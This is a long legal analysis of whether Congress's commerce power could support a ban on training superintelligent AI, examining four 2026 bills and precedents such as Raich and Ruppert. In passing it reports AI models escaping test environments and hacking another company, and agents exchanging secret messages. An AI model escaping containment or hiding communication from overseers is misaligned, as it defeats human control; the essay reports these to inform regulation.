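- A licensing scheme combines the ban with permits for developers, monitoring of their work, and rules on deployment, which means releasing a model to users.
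- A supply-chain scheme puts the ban inside a regulation of everything a developer buys or sells, from chips and rented cloud computing to access to finished models and copies of their weights.

Some supporters of a ban want to prevent any trade in superintelligence rather than keep it orderly. The Supreme Court accepted more than a century ago that abolishing a market can be a way of regulating it.

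### Why a prohibition counts as regulation

In 1895 Congress made it a crime to send lottery tickets from one state to another. Prosecutors charged Charles Champion with conspiring to ship tickets for a Paraguayan lottery from Texas to California by Wells Fargo express. His lawyers argued that the tickets were not articles of commerce, and that the power to regulate commerce let Congress set rules for it but not forbid it.

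The Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Champion v. Ames* (1903). Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that people bought and sold the tickets, and that carrying them between states for a fee was commerce. He concluded that the Constitution lets Congress choose how to regulate commerce, and that Congress may ban traffic that is itself harmful. He cited an earlier federal law against shipping diseased cattle across state lines. Harlan also reasoned that if a state could protect its own people from the "widespread pestilence of lotteries", Congress could protect the whole country from interstate lottery traffic.

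Chief Justice Melville Fuller objected in dissent that Congress's real aim was to suppress gambling, which was a matter for the states' police power. His objection resembled Marshall's warning about pretext, and for a while it had some success. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Court struck down a federal law against shipping goods from factories that employed children. It distinguished *Champion*, reasoning that lottery tickets were harmful in themselves and cotton cloth was not. *Darby* overruled *Hammer* in 1941. A federal ban on selling dangerous AI models across state lines would have had a fair chance even under *Hammer*, because the alleged danger comes from the model and not from the conditions of its production.

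Congress can therefore ban companies from selling access to a covered model to customers in other states, or from sending its weights there, and it can do so for safety reasons. Such a law would meet the requirement that Congress be regulating an interstate market.

*Champion* upheld only a ban on interstate traffic in lottery tickets. Harlan stressed that Congress had not interfered with lottery business conducted entirely within a state, so a man could print tickets in Dallas and sell them there without breaking the federal law. A training ban is more like a law against printing the tickets. *Champion* supports regulating the interstate market for models, but the government still needs the Necessary and Proper Clause to ban training them.

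### Four bills in the 119th Congress

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now H.R. 10538, in September 2026. Sanders had earlier introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, where Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is sponsoring the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is before the U.S. House of Representatives, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for it, led by Representative Jay Obernolte of California.

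Three of the four use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The lowest threshold is 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic.

| Bill | Introduced | What it covers | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | September 2026 | Superintelligence, and "advanced" systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train | Development and deployment |
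| Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | March 2026 | Data centers that develop or run AI at scale, and some others above 20 megawatts | Construction, upgrades, and some exports of computing hardware |
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 2025 | Systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Deployment by developers who refuse federal testing |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | General-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Mostly undisclosed or unaudited risks; in an emergency, development and use as well |

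### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Only H.R. 10538 would permanently ban a kind of AI. As Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it forbids anyone to build or deploy superintelligence, defined as a system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The summary that Sanders and Casar had issued three weeks earlier made the first test broader by including systems that only match human performance or could easily be modified to do so.

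The bill would also pause work on advanced systems, defined by the 10²⁵ threshold. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, according to Stan, companies could build or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a model publicly. The bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions, or to help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

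Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers, and that the secretary could adjust the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed. Sanders and Casar also want the department to monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would be subject to the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

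H.R. 10538 would regulate the market in advanced AI models through licensing. Companies with a charter could take part in that market, but no charter would cover superintelligence. Federal drug law treats Schedule I drugs in much the same way.

The sponsors haven't presented it that way. Their summary does not mention interstate commerce, and neither does *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The release describes AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and warns that AI could help someone make a bioweapon that kills tens of millions of people. In it, Casar complains that AI faces less regulation than "the average food truck". These are all public safety arguments that a state legislator could also make.

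A law can be valid even if Congress does not name the power it is using, as the Supreme Court held in *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), a rent control case. House rules require members to name a constitutional power when they introduce a bill, but the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Authority Statements* explains that the statement is not part of the bill and appears only in the Congressional Record. A judge is unlikely to give the statement much weight.

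Findings about how local training affects the market would be more useful. Congress had made such findings about drugs, and the majority in *Raich* relied on them, though O'Connor thought they were too general. A court reviewing H.R. 10538 could infer the connection between local training and the market without findings, but the bill's supporters would be foolish to rely on that when Congress could add a page of them.

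The bill's sponsors will probably get a chance to revise it, because the 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then dies. Sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce the bill under a new number and restart the committee process. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered H.R. 10538 unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won the November elections, and Wilkins quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona calling for a pause and a superintelligence ban to be at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI and could veto a new bill. If a ban of this kind reaches a court, its text will probably differ from the present bill.

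### The other three bills

Sanders's data center bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that provide for federal review of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and limit the centers' effects on electricity bills and the environment. A later law would also have to end the moratorium expressly. The bill does not regulate AI models themselves. Construction on this scale is plainly economic activity, so the government could defend the moratorium under *Wickard* and would hardly need the larger-scheme argument. The Senate bill's findings quote Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and several chief executives on the dangers of AI but do not mention interstate commerce.

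The same bill would forbid exports of computing hardware for use in AI data centers, or in training or deploying AI at scale, to countries without comparable laws. This export ban would directly regulate foreign commerce, but it would not affect a firm in Ohio that already has its chips and its building. The firm could not upgrade the building, but it could train whatever its existing machines could handle. It would also be hard to argue that a domestic training run undercuts a rule about exports.

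Hawley's bill has a closer connection to interstate trade. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, and no one could deploy an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" without taking part and handing over code, training data and weights on request. The bill defines deploying a system as releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. CongressDocket, a site that summarizes legislation, gives the 10²⁶ threshold. The bill has not moved since it was referred to committee on the day Hawley introduced it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025).

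The prohibition in Hawley's bill applies only to deployment, but the duty to take part in testing begins earlier. It covers anyone who designs, produces or owns an advanced system intended for interstate or foreign trade, and a developer can become subject to it by preparing to start a training run. A company that intended to sell its model would therefore have to give the government information before it had anything to sell. This is a modest application of the reasoning in *Darby*, where the Court upheld wage rules for employers who produced goods for interstate commerce. The firm in the in-house run does not intend to sell its model, so it could argue that it is not building for use in commerce and that the duty does not apply to it.

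The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, has the most careful commerce language of the four. It defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a frontier developer as an entity "operating in" such commerce. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an annual outside audit. The plan would cover decisions about using a model internally and releasing it, as well as the security of unpublished weights. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed organization to assess their risk controls.

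The bill would also let the government stop a training run. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Of the powers in these four bills, this one may fit Scalia's reasoning best, because it would temporarily restrain local conduct as part of a scheme that regulates the same companies and models when they enter the market.

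The FRONTIER Act's definition may not cover a model that a firm is still training and has never shown to anyone, because such a model is not obviously "made available or used" in interstate commerce. The Supreme Court read similar words narrowly in *Jones v. United States* (2000), holding that a federal arson law about buildings "used in" commerce did not cover a private home, even though the house received natural gas from another state and had an out-of-state mortgage. A firm that uses its model in a business has a weaker argument for exclusion than a homeowner does. But if a court followed *Jones*, the cautious wording that protects the Act from a constitutional challenge could also exclude an in-house training run.

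### The circularity objection

The test in *Lopez* is whether a local prohibition is an essential part of a larger regulation. If Congress banned training and nothing else, the ban would not be part of a larger regulation, and private training could undercut only the ban itself. If that were enough, any criminal law could pass the test, including the one struck down in *Lopez*, since carrying guns near schools undermines a policy against guns near schools.

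This objection succeeds against a stand-alone ban. The government would have to drop the larger-scheme argument and argue instead that training is itself economic activity that substantially affects commerce, or rely on a requirement that each case have a link to commerce.

A training ban would be part of a larger regulation if the statute also banned the sale of covered models across state lines. Under *Champion*, prohibiting a market counts as regulating it. The statute would then contain two rules about different conduct, and the training ban would help enforce the sales ban, because nobody can sell a model that nobody has trained. Scalia analyzed the ban on homegrown marijuana the same way.

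An opponent could answer that the Controlled Substances Act did far more than prohibit drugs. Stevens contrasted its length and detail with the "brief, single-subject statute" in *Lopez*, and a one-page act containing two prohibitions would look much more like the *Lopez* statute. But it is hard to see why the length of the act should decide the matter. Marijuana was in Schedule I, where almost all activity involving a drug was illegal. Scalia refused an exemption because marijuana is fungible and could be diverted to the illegal market, and those reasons would have been just as strong if Congress had never regulated morphine. A short act that banned the sale, cultivation and possession of marijuana and mentioned no other drug would probably have survived.

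The federal ban on biological weapons is roughly similar to a training ban. It makes it a crime to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or possess such a weapon, and no licensed trade in them exists. Justice Stevens cited the law in *Raich*, but it supports a training ban less than it seems to, because the Court mentioned it only in passing and Congress had enacted it to carry out a treaty.

A better objection is that this reply would let Congress prohibit the production of nearly anything, since anyone who wants to ban making a thing can add a sentence that bans selling it. That is close to what O'Connor meant when she called *Lopez* a drafting guide.

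The problem is harder with superintelligence, because the sale of such a system is not what its opponents fear most. A developer could lose control of one in its own building, causing a disaster before the system was ever offered for sale. A judge might well suspect that Congress had added the ban on sales to support the ban on training, rather than the reverse. But after *Darby*, courts are not supposed to strike down a ban on interstate shipments because of Congress's motive, and Scalia asked only whether the local rule helped make the market regulation effective, which a training ban would do. The government would probably win the point under existing law, but a judge looking for a way to limit *Raich* could reasonably choose this case.

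Nobody sells superintelligence yet, which raises the separate question of whether it is proper for Congress to regulate a product that does not exist. That is a good reason to attach the ban to an existing market. Companies already sell access to advanced models in every state. If Congress licensed that trade and excluded superintelligence from it, the scheme would do much more than impose a prohibition, and the circularity objection would be much weaker.

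H.R. 10538 gets this benefit only once its charters are available. During the pause, the department would have no finished rules and would issue no charters, yet developers would have to stop work. The government could argue that a freeze keeps companies from racing ahead of the rules while officials write them, and a court might accept that for a year or so. But the pause has no fixed end. If a president who disliked the law never staffed the department, the pause on new systems would continue indefinitely without the licensing rules that were supposed to justify it. The sponsors could reduce the risk by setting a deadline and by expressly banning the sale of new advanced models across state lines during the pause, so that *Champion* would cover the pause as well.

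A training ban would have to work together with market rules, not just appear beside them. The school-zone gun ban was in the same section of the federal criminal code as the rules for licensed gun dealers, and the Court still struck it down.

### The in-house run under each design

For the reasons already given, a ban alone would not connect an in-house training run to any regulated market. A licensing scheme would make that connection easier to show. H.R. 10538 would require a charter to build advanced AI, as well as to sell it, so a firm that began training without one would immediately violate the scheme and give inspectors a reason to visit. The government could also use the *Wickard* argument, because the firm's model might take a customer from a chartered company.

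Still, the firm in the in-house run can reasonably distinguish itself from the employers in *Darby*. They were already shipping lumber to other states, and Congress regulated the wages they paid and the records they kept because of that trade. The firm sells nothing, so it can say that the department's rules exist to supervise companies that put models on the market, and that it isn't one of them. The government would have to reply by predicting that the firm might change its mind and sell the model, that an employee might leak the weights, or that a thief might take them. Some of those predictions may be very good, but they all concern what could happen to the model after the run has finished.

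A supply-chain scheme depends less on predictions, because a firm that starts training has already bought chips in the regulated market. Congress could require sellers to record who buys large quantities of advanced chips, and could require buyers to register the chips, report large training runs, and not use the chips for a run that the law forbids. A forbidden in-house run would then be a misuse of regulated goods. It would also produce a regulated good, because the scheme would control who may hold, copy or transfer a set of weights from the moment it existed. Both the chips and the weights would therefore connect the firm to an interstate market.

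The Court has allowed Congress to control goods well after they have crossed a state line. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1948), a druggist in Columbus, Georgia, had bought a bottle of sulfa tablets from a wholesaler in Atlanta, which had received it from Chicago. He moved some of the tablets into small boxes without the warnings that federal law required and sold them. The Court upheld his conviction, although the sales were local and the interstate shipment had ended before he bought the bottle. The comparison to AI training is limited, because Sullivan was at least selling something, and the government was regulating how he labeled it. But the case makes it hard to argue that Congress loses its authority over a chip once the interstate shipment ends.

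A training ban would also have a stronger connection to commerce as part of a supply-chain scheme than as a statute that only requires prosecutors to show that the chip once crossed a border. Under such a scheme, Congress would be regulating the trade in advanced chips because of what buyers can compute with them, and a rule about what they compute is plainly related to that trade.

Some in-house training runs would still be difficult to regulate on this basis. A firm that bought its chips before the law took effect would not have accepted any conditions of sale. Congress could require existing owners to register their chips, on the theory that unregistered chips would supply a second-hand market outside the system. That theory is plausible, but the link to commerce is more remote than with a condition of sale. A firm that designed and made its own chips in the same state as its data center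 would be even harder to regulate, but very few firms could do that.

A supply-chain scheme therefore gives the in-house run its closest link to a regulated market. None of the four bills contains a complete scheme, but they include parts of one. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to secure unpublished weights, and the data center bill controls some hardware exports. Hawley's bill would have the Secretary of Energy send Congress proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services. H.R. 10538 provides for charters and inspections. If its sponsors introduce it again in January, the most useful constitutional addition would be rules for selling chips and renting computing power domestically, which would apply to many companies that do not intend to build superintelligence.

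## Would the regulation fail if some training stayed legal?

Regulating the trade in AI models gives Congress a market to protect. Under Scalia's rule, Congress must also have reason to think that its regulation "could be undercut" if private training stayed legal. This was easy to believe about homegrown marijuana, because officers could not tell it from other marijuana and growers could easily divert it to the market. AI models are at least as easy to divert, but they are easier to tell apart, and a very large training run would be hard to hide.

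### Telling one model from another

Customers care which AI model they get because models differ in what they can do, whereas a marijuana smoker may not care where the plant was grown. Anyone with two sets of weights can also quickly check whether the files are identical, so models can be told apart much as rifles can by their serial numbers.

But a little more training changes the numbers in a model's file, and a simple comparison then finds no match. An inspector also can't tell from the weights how much computation produced them. The inspector can count the parameters, but the number of operations also depends on the amount of training data, which the file need not record. A company accused of selling a model trained above a legal threshold could say that it had stayed below the threshold and had reproduced the model's abilities with a method that used less computation.

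That excuse would be believable, because developers often train one model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. According to Just Security, an online law journal, OpenAI told a House committee that employees of DeepSeek, one of the three, had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

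Anthropic traced the copying largely through account records, such as IP addresses and the data attached to each request. A firm that lets no outsider use its model has no such records to give the government. But competitors can't distill a model without querying it, so these incidents are better evidence about models already on sale than about the in-house run.

### How a private model reaches the market

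Scalia wrote that homegrown marijuana was "never more than an instant from the interstate market". That is close to literally true of a model's weights, which can be copied in minutes or hours. The amount of marijuana that leaks is limited by the amount that people grow, but copying weights leaves the original intact, so one leaked copy could supply everyone with the hardware to run the model. A single leak from one AI firm might therefore be enough to defeat the regulation, whereas Stevens worried about small leaks from many growers.

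A private model reaches the market most simply when its owner decides to sell it. Developers normally test a model internally before they release it, so a product on sale today was probably an in-house model a few months ago. A ban on selling the most capable models would also make them very scarce on the market, which would raise the value of any that a firm already had. The Supreme Court noted in *Raich* that one reason for limiting wheat grown for home use was that rising prices could draw it into the market.

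A firm could also distill its own model. Anthropic points out that leading laboratories routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions for their customers. If private training stayed legal, a firm could train a forbidden model, never release it, and sell a small model that had learned from it. The small model might fall below every threshold in the statute. The firm in the in-house run sells no products built on its model, but an exemption for such firms would rely on their word, because inspecting a product might not reveal how it was made. Distillation is probably the government's best example, because it ends in a sale on the regulated market and doesn't depend on theft or accident.

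A firm might instead publish its weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months. It also describes how GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. All of these gaps are short compared with the time it takes to pass a statute, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

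There is less evidence of theft. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, report in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that unauthorized people gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. But people can use a model without having its weights, which a thief would need to run a separate copy.

Models have also escaped on their own. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment in July 2026 and hacked into another AI company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, describe escapes from internal testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Raich*, Justice Stevens doubted that California had "hermetically sealed" medical marijuana off from the larger market. A judge aware of these incidents might similarly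 doubt a firm's promise to keep its model contained.

If the statute regulated only the buying and selling of models, however, a model that escaped and broke into another company's computers could do enormous damage without undercutting the regulation, because an escape is not a sale. The government would again have to argue that training is dangerous, which is a police-power argument. The sponsors could avoid this by also forbidding anyone to operate an unlicensed model across state lines. An escape would then directly defeat a rule about interstate activity, and Congress could ban private training partly to prevent that.

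### Cheaper runs and scattered ones

A compute threshold exempts any training run below it, and the exemption covers more capable models as developers learn to get more ability from the same compute. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the company may have spent about $43,000 developing GPT-2, an early language model from 2019. Training an equivalent model now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. If the decline was even over seven years, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At the same pace, reaching any given level of ability would cost a tenth as much after two and a half years.

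Some of the saving comes from better chips, which make each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations needed. A threshold counted in operations should therefore go out of date more slowly than prices fall. It would still go out of date, which is a good reason for H.R. 10538 to let the new department's secretary adjust it.

Developers can also divide one training run among several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data center. If the law applied only to large data centers, a firm could avoid it by using several smaller ones. A threshold on the total number of operations in a run would still cover that firm, although an inspector who visited only one of the sites might not notice anything unusual.

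If the firm divided the work among sites in different states, it could no longer claim that its training run was local. The machines have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and those updates would travel over interstate networks, whose use Congress can regulate directly.

### What an inspector can see

The best evidence against the government is the size of frontier training runs, which produce the most advanced models. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that during training. At the training speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips three months. Newer chips are faster, but a developer would still need thousands of them. They would fill a large building, draw as much power as a town, and come from very few suppliers. Biometric Update, a trade publication, says Hawley's bill sets its threshold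 at 10²⁶ to cover only frontier models and leave routine commercial AI alone.

Justice Thomas's argument about morphine seems stronger for AI than it was for marijuana. Federal agents could not have inspected every medical marijuana user's garden in California, but they could put an inspector in every building that holds tens of thousands of advanced chips. If officials can find and watch the exempt firms, Congress has less reason to fear an exemption.

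The threshold in H.R. 10538 is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size would take about 3,200 of the older chips three months. Many companies could pay for that, and the building would be inconspicuous. The lower threshold makes the bill cover more harmless work, but it also makes the government's claim about enforcement more believable.

Even a huge building reveals little about what the chips inside it are doing, because the same machines can train a model or answer customers' questions. An inspector could learn what the chips were computing from the firm's logs, if the firm kept honest ones. But training for sale and training for internal use are the same computation and differ only in what the firm intends to do afterward, so the logs can't show which one it is if the firm hasn't decided yet. An inspector who discovered a leak the next morning would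 be too late to do anything about it.

Large training runs are visible, so Congress could try supervising them. That does not make a ban unreasonable, because a single failure of supervision could cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent. But the government would have a harder time arguing that an exemption would be impossible to police, which was half of Scalia's argument about marijuana.

### How much harmless conduct a ban may cover

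Any threshold will cover some models that would never have hurt anyone. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem during Prohibition, when Congress banned beer too weak to make people drunk.

Jacob Ruppert's New York brewery made beer with at most 2.75 percent alcohol by weight. A federal law passed at the end of the First World War had banned intoxicating drinks, and in October 1919 Congress extended it to all beer with at least half a percent of alcohol by volume. Ruppert sued, and the government accepted for the purposes of the case that his beer was not intoxicating. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the ban 5–4 in *Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920).

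Justice Louis Brandeis reasoned that nobody could enforce a liquor law if every case depended on whether a particular drink was intoxicating. He found that the law in 42 of the 48 states treated malt liquor with more than 2 percent alcohol as intoxicating, whatever its actual effect. Eighteen states drew the line at half a percent. The Attorney General had warned that if each jury had to decide the question for itself, the government could expect "but little in the way of practical results".

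A compute threshold works in much the same way. A prosecutor would struggle to prove to a jury that a particular model could have overthrown the government, but could prove that the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Ruppert* suggests that Congress may ban the whole class for that reason. But Brandeis could point to decades of experience in the states, and Congress has no comparable experience with compute thresholds.

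Justice James McReynolds objected in dissent, much as Madison might have, that Congress had derived a power to ban intoxicating drinks from its war powers, and then a power to ban harmless drinks from the power to ban intoxicating ones. He asked why it could not go on to forbid planting barley or making bottles and kegs. Brandeis called this sort of argument "a mere matter of words", because he thought Congress had a single power to suppress the liquor trade effectively and did not need a new one for each step. His reasoning answers the objection to deriving one power from another, but he did not say where Congress must stop. A few months later, in the *National Prohibition Cases*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that "there are limits" to which drinks Congress may ban as a means of enforcement. It held that the half-percent rule was within those limits but did not say what would exceed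 them.

*James Everard's Breweries v. Day* (1924) is closer to the in-house run because it involved an exemption based on purpose. The Eighteenth Amendment banned alcohol only "for beverage purposes". In 1921 Congress nevertheless stopped doctors from prescribing beer as medicine, while letting them prescribe limited amounts of wine and spirits. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that medicinal beer "opens many doors to clandestine traffic", since a bottle of stout is the same whether a patient or a drinker gets it. A model trained for internal use is likewise the same as one trained for sale.

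Before Congress passed that law, a House committee held several days of hearings in May 1921. In a statement to the committee, 104 leading physicians and scientists said that doctors had other ways to meet any medical purpose beer served. Only one doctor appeared in favor of medicinal beer. Even a lawyer for the brewer Anheuser-Busch told the committee that nobody could enforce Prohibition if doctors could prescribe beer. The Court relied partly on this evidence when it held that the law was not an arbitrary ban on a valuable medicine. Supporters of a training ban would find it harder to show that they were not arbitrarily banning something valuable, because hardly anyone thinks advanced AI has as little use as medicinal beer.

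In *Westfall v. United States* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had helped the branch manager of a state bank issue a fraudulent certificate of deposit for $10,000. The bank belonged to the Federal Reserve System, and federal law punished frauds on member banks whether or not the federal reserve banks lost any money. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law may "embrace more than the precise thing to be prevented" if that is necessary to prevent it. Stevens later relied on this principle in *Raich*.

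Holmes also reasoned that the bank had chosen to join the federal system and that every such fraud weakened that system a little. A company that takes a federal charter to build AI is in a similar position. The firm doing the in-house run has not joined any federal system, so *Westfall* gives the government a useful principle but is only a partial precedent.

None of these cases depended on the commerce power. The first involved war powers, the second a since-repealed amendment, and the third Congress's authority over a national banking system. But the Court in *Everard's Breweries* also relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause and on *McCulloch*, so its reasoning applies beyond Prohibition. Together the cases give Congress a good deal of room to ban harmless training if it can explain why a narrower ban would be hard to enforce.

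### Whether a milder law would do as well

People who want Congress to act disagree about how much it needs to ban. One alternative is Sanders's moratorium on data center construction. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) reproduces its findings, which quote public letters calling for a pause in training powerful systems and a prohibition on superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour think that stopping construction would not address the danger, since companies could train in their existing data centers, improve their algorithms, or move abroad.

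Limiting the supply of chips might work better. Anthropic argues that restricting access to advanced chips limits both direct training and large-scale distillation. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, since it competes with the laboratories it accuses and has long supported export controls. But the mechanism is simple enough, at least for firms that don't already have the chips they need.

Another option is to intervene after training. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. The companies would have to report incidents and build the means to comply. This would interfere much less with ordinary research, but it would work only if the government learned about a dangerous model while the company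 could still switch it off.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes any ban on advances in AI. In a statement published by the foundation, he argued that many of the worst risks are speculative, that testing and security work can continue alongside development, and that China will not stop just because the United States does.

Castro may be right about policy, but these arguments would probably not win a case about congressional power. *Everard's Breweries* repeated Marshall's rule that judges may not inquire "into the degree of" a law's necessity once the law is really calculated to achieve a legitimate object. So Congress could choose a ban even if licensing might have worked about as well. A regulation also doesn't have to succeed everywhere. In *Raich*, Stevens observed that the drug trade had thrived despite vigorous enforcement,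 and treated this as a reason to expect abuse of California's exemption. Leahy and Alfour themselves think a domestic ban is not enough and want an international agreement, and H.R. 10538 would make it American policy to pursue one.

The alternatives would matter more to a judge who shared Thomas's view that a law must have a direct and obvious relation to its object. Such a judge might ask why the government could not allow an in-house training run under guard. Answering that inspectors sometimes miss violations would be weak unless Congress had evidence for it.

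### The complaint that the ban covers present systems

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argued that H.R. 10538 would outlaw AI that companies already use. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy, inside a company or outside it, a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. One of these is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Schlangen pointed out that the bill's sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

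The definition of superintelligence is open to a similar complaint, because Sanders and Casar included systems that only match human performance. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model the day they announced the bill, and that the company's president said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of mental work. Schlangen's reading seems right on the wording he quotes, although a court might read the bill more narrowly to avoid shutting down much of an industry.

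This breadth helps the government's commerce power argument in one way, because a ban that covered existing products would plainly regulate an existing market.

In another respect, *Ruppert* hurts the government's case. Brandeis let Congress ban harmless beer because a fixed alcohol percentage spared juries from arguing about whether each drink was intoxicating. Under the precursor test, juries would have to argue about whether each model had a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The test is as broad as the ban in *Ruppert* but lacks the fixed line that justified that ban. The 10²⁵ threshold is much easier to defend on this ground, even though it also covers harmless systems.

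Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Schlangen noted that H.R. 10538 uses the term once and never defines it. A shorter bill with a proper definition would meet some of the objections about breadth. But a laboratory can pursue recursive self-improvement entirely in its own building with its own models, so a bill that prohibited it and regulated nothing else would be a bare ban. Casar would have to keep some market regulation in the bill.

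### What Congress should find

The government does not strictly need findings, because the majority in *Raich* gave a strong presumption of validity to Congress's judgment that an exemption would undermine orderly enforcement. Relying on that presumption would be risky, however, because other judges have asked for more. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, insisted on facts about home distilling.

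The findings in the current bills are not much help. In the data center bill, the U.S. Congress would record Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things", along with the fortunes of several executives. This may persuade voters, but it has no bearing on whether private training would undercut a regulation of the AI market. More useful findings would state that:

1. Companies buy and sell advanced chips, rented computing power, access to models and copies of weights across state lines, and the act regulates that trade.
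2. Firms can quickly turn a privately trained model into a product, either by releasing it or by distilling it into a smaller one, and they have a financial reason to do so.
3. Weights can spread by publication, theft or escape, and officials cannot retrieve them afterward. Congress should cite dated incidents and say which of them involved models that nobody had yet sold.
4. Inspectors cannot reliably tell a run for sale from a run for internal use, or work out from a finished model how much computation went into it.
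5. The chosen threshold catches the models that could undercut the regulation, and a case-by-case test of danger would be too hard to enforce.
6. Registration and inspection would not be enough without a ban, for reasons that witnesses have explained at a hearing.

The last finding goes beyond what current law seems to require, but it would answer the objection that large runs are easy to watch. It is also the hardest to support, because the government has little experience inspecting training runs and witnesses would mostly be predicting how inspection might fail. Congress may act on reasonable predictions, though a year of mandatory registration would improve them.

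### Three training runs

The strength of the argument depends on the kind of training that the government wants to stop.

The necessity argument is strong in the easy case, where a developer trains a frontier model to sell. The developer is making a product for customers in every state, much as the lumber mill did in *Darby*. If Congress may forbid the sale, it can reasonably forbid the production that leads to it, because a finished model could reach customers before officials had time to act. The government would not need to predict that the model would be stolen or escape, and many judges would consider the training itself economic activity.

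The argument that the regulation would fail is reasonably good for the in-house run, provided that the ban is part of a licensing or supply-chain scheme. The firm could later sell the model or use it to train a smaller one for sale, and an inspector could not tell whether it intended to. A court that followed Scalia and deferred to Congress about the facts would probably accept this argument. The firm could reply that it is one of a few identifiable companies, that it would welcome an inspector, and that every danger the government describes lies in the future. It might even run its machines with no outside connection. But the majority in *Raich* repeated that courts may not "excise, as trivial, individual instances" of a class that Congress can regulate, so a careful firm might lose because of what less careful firms would do.

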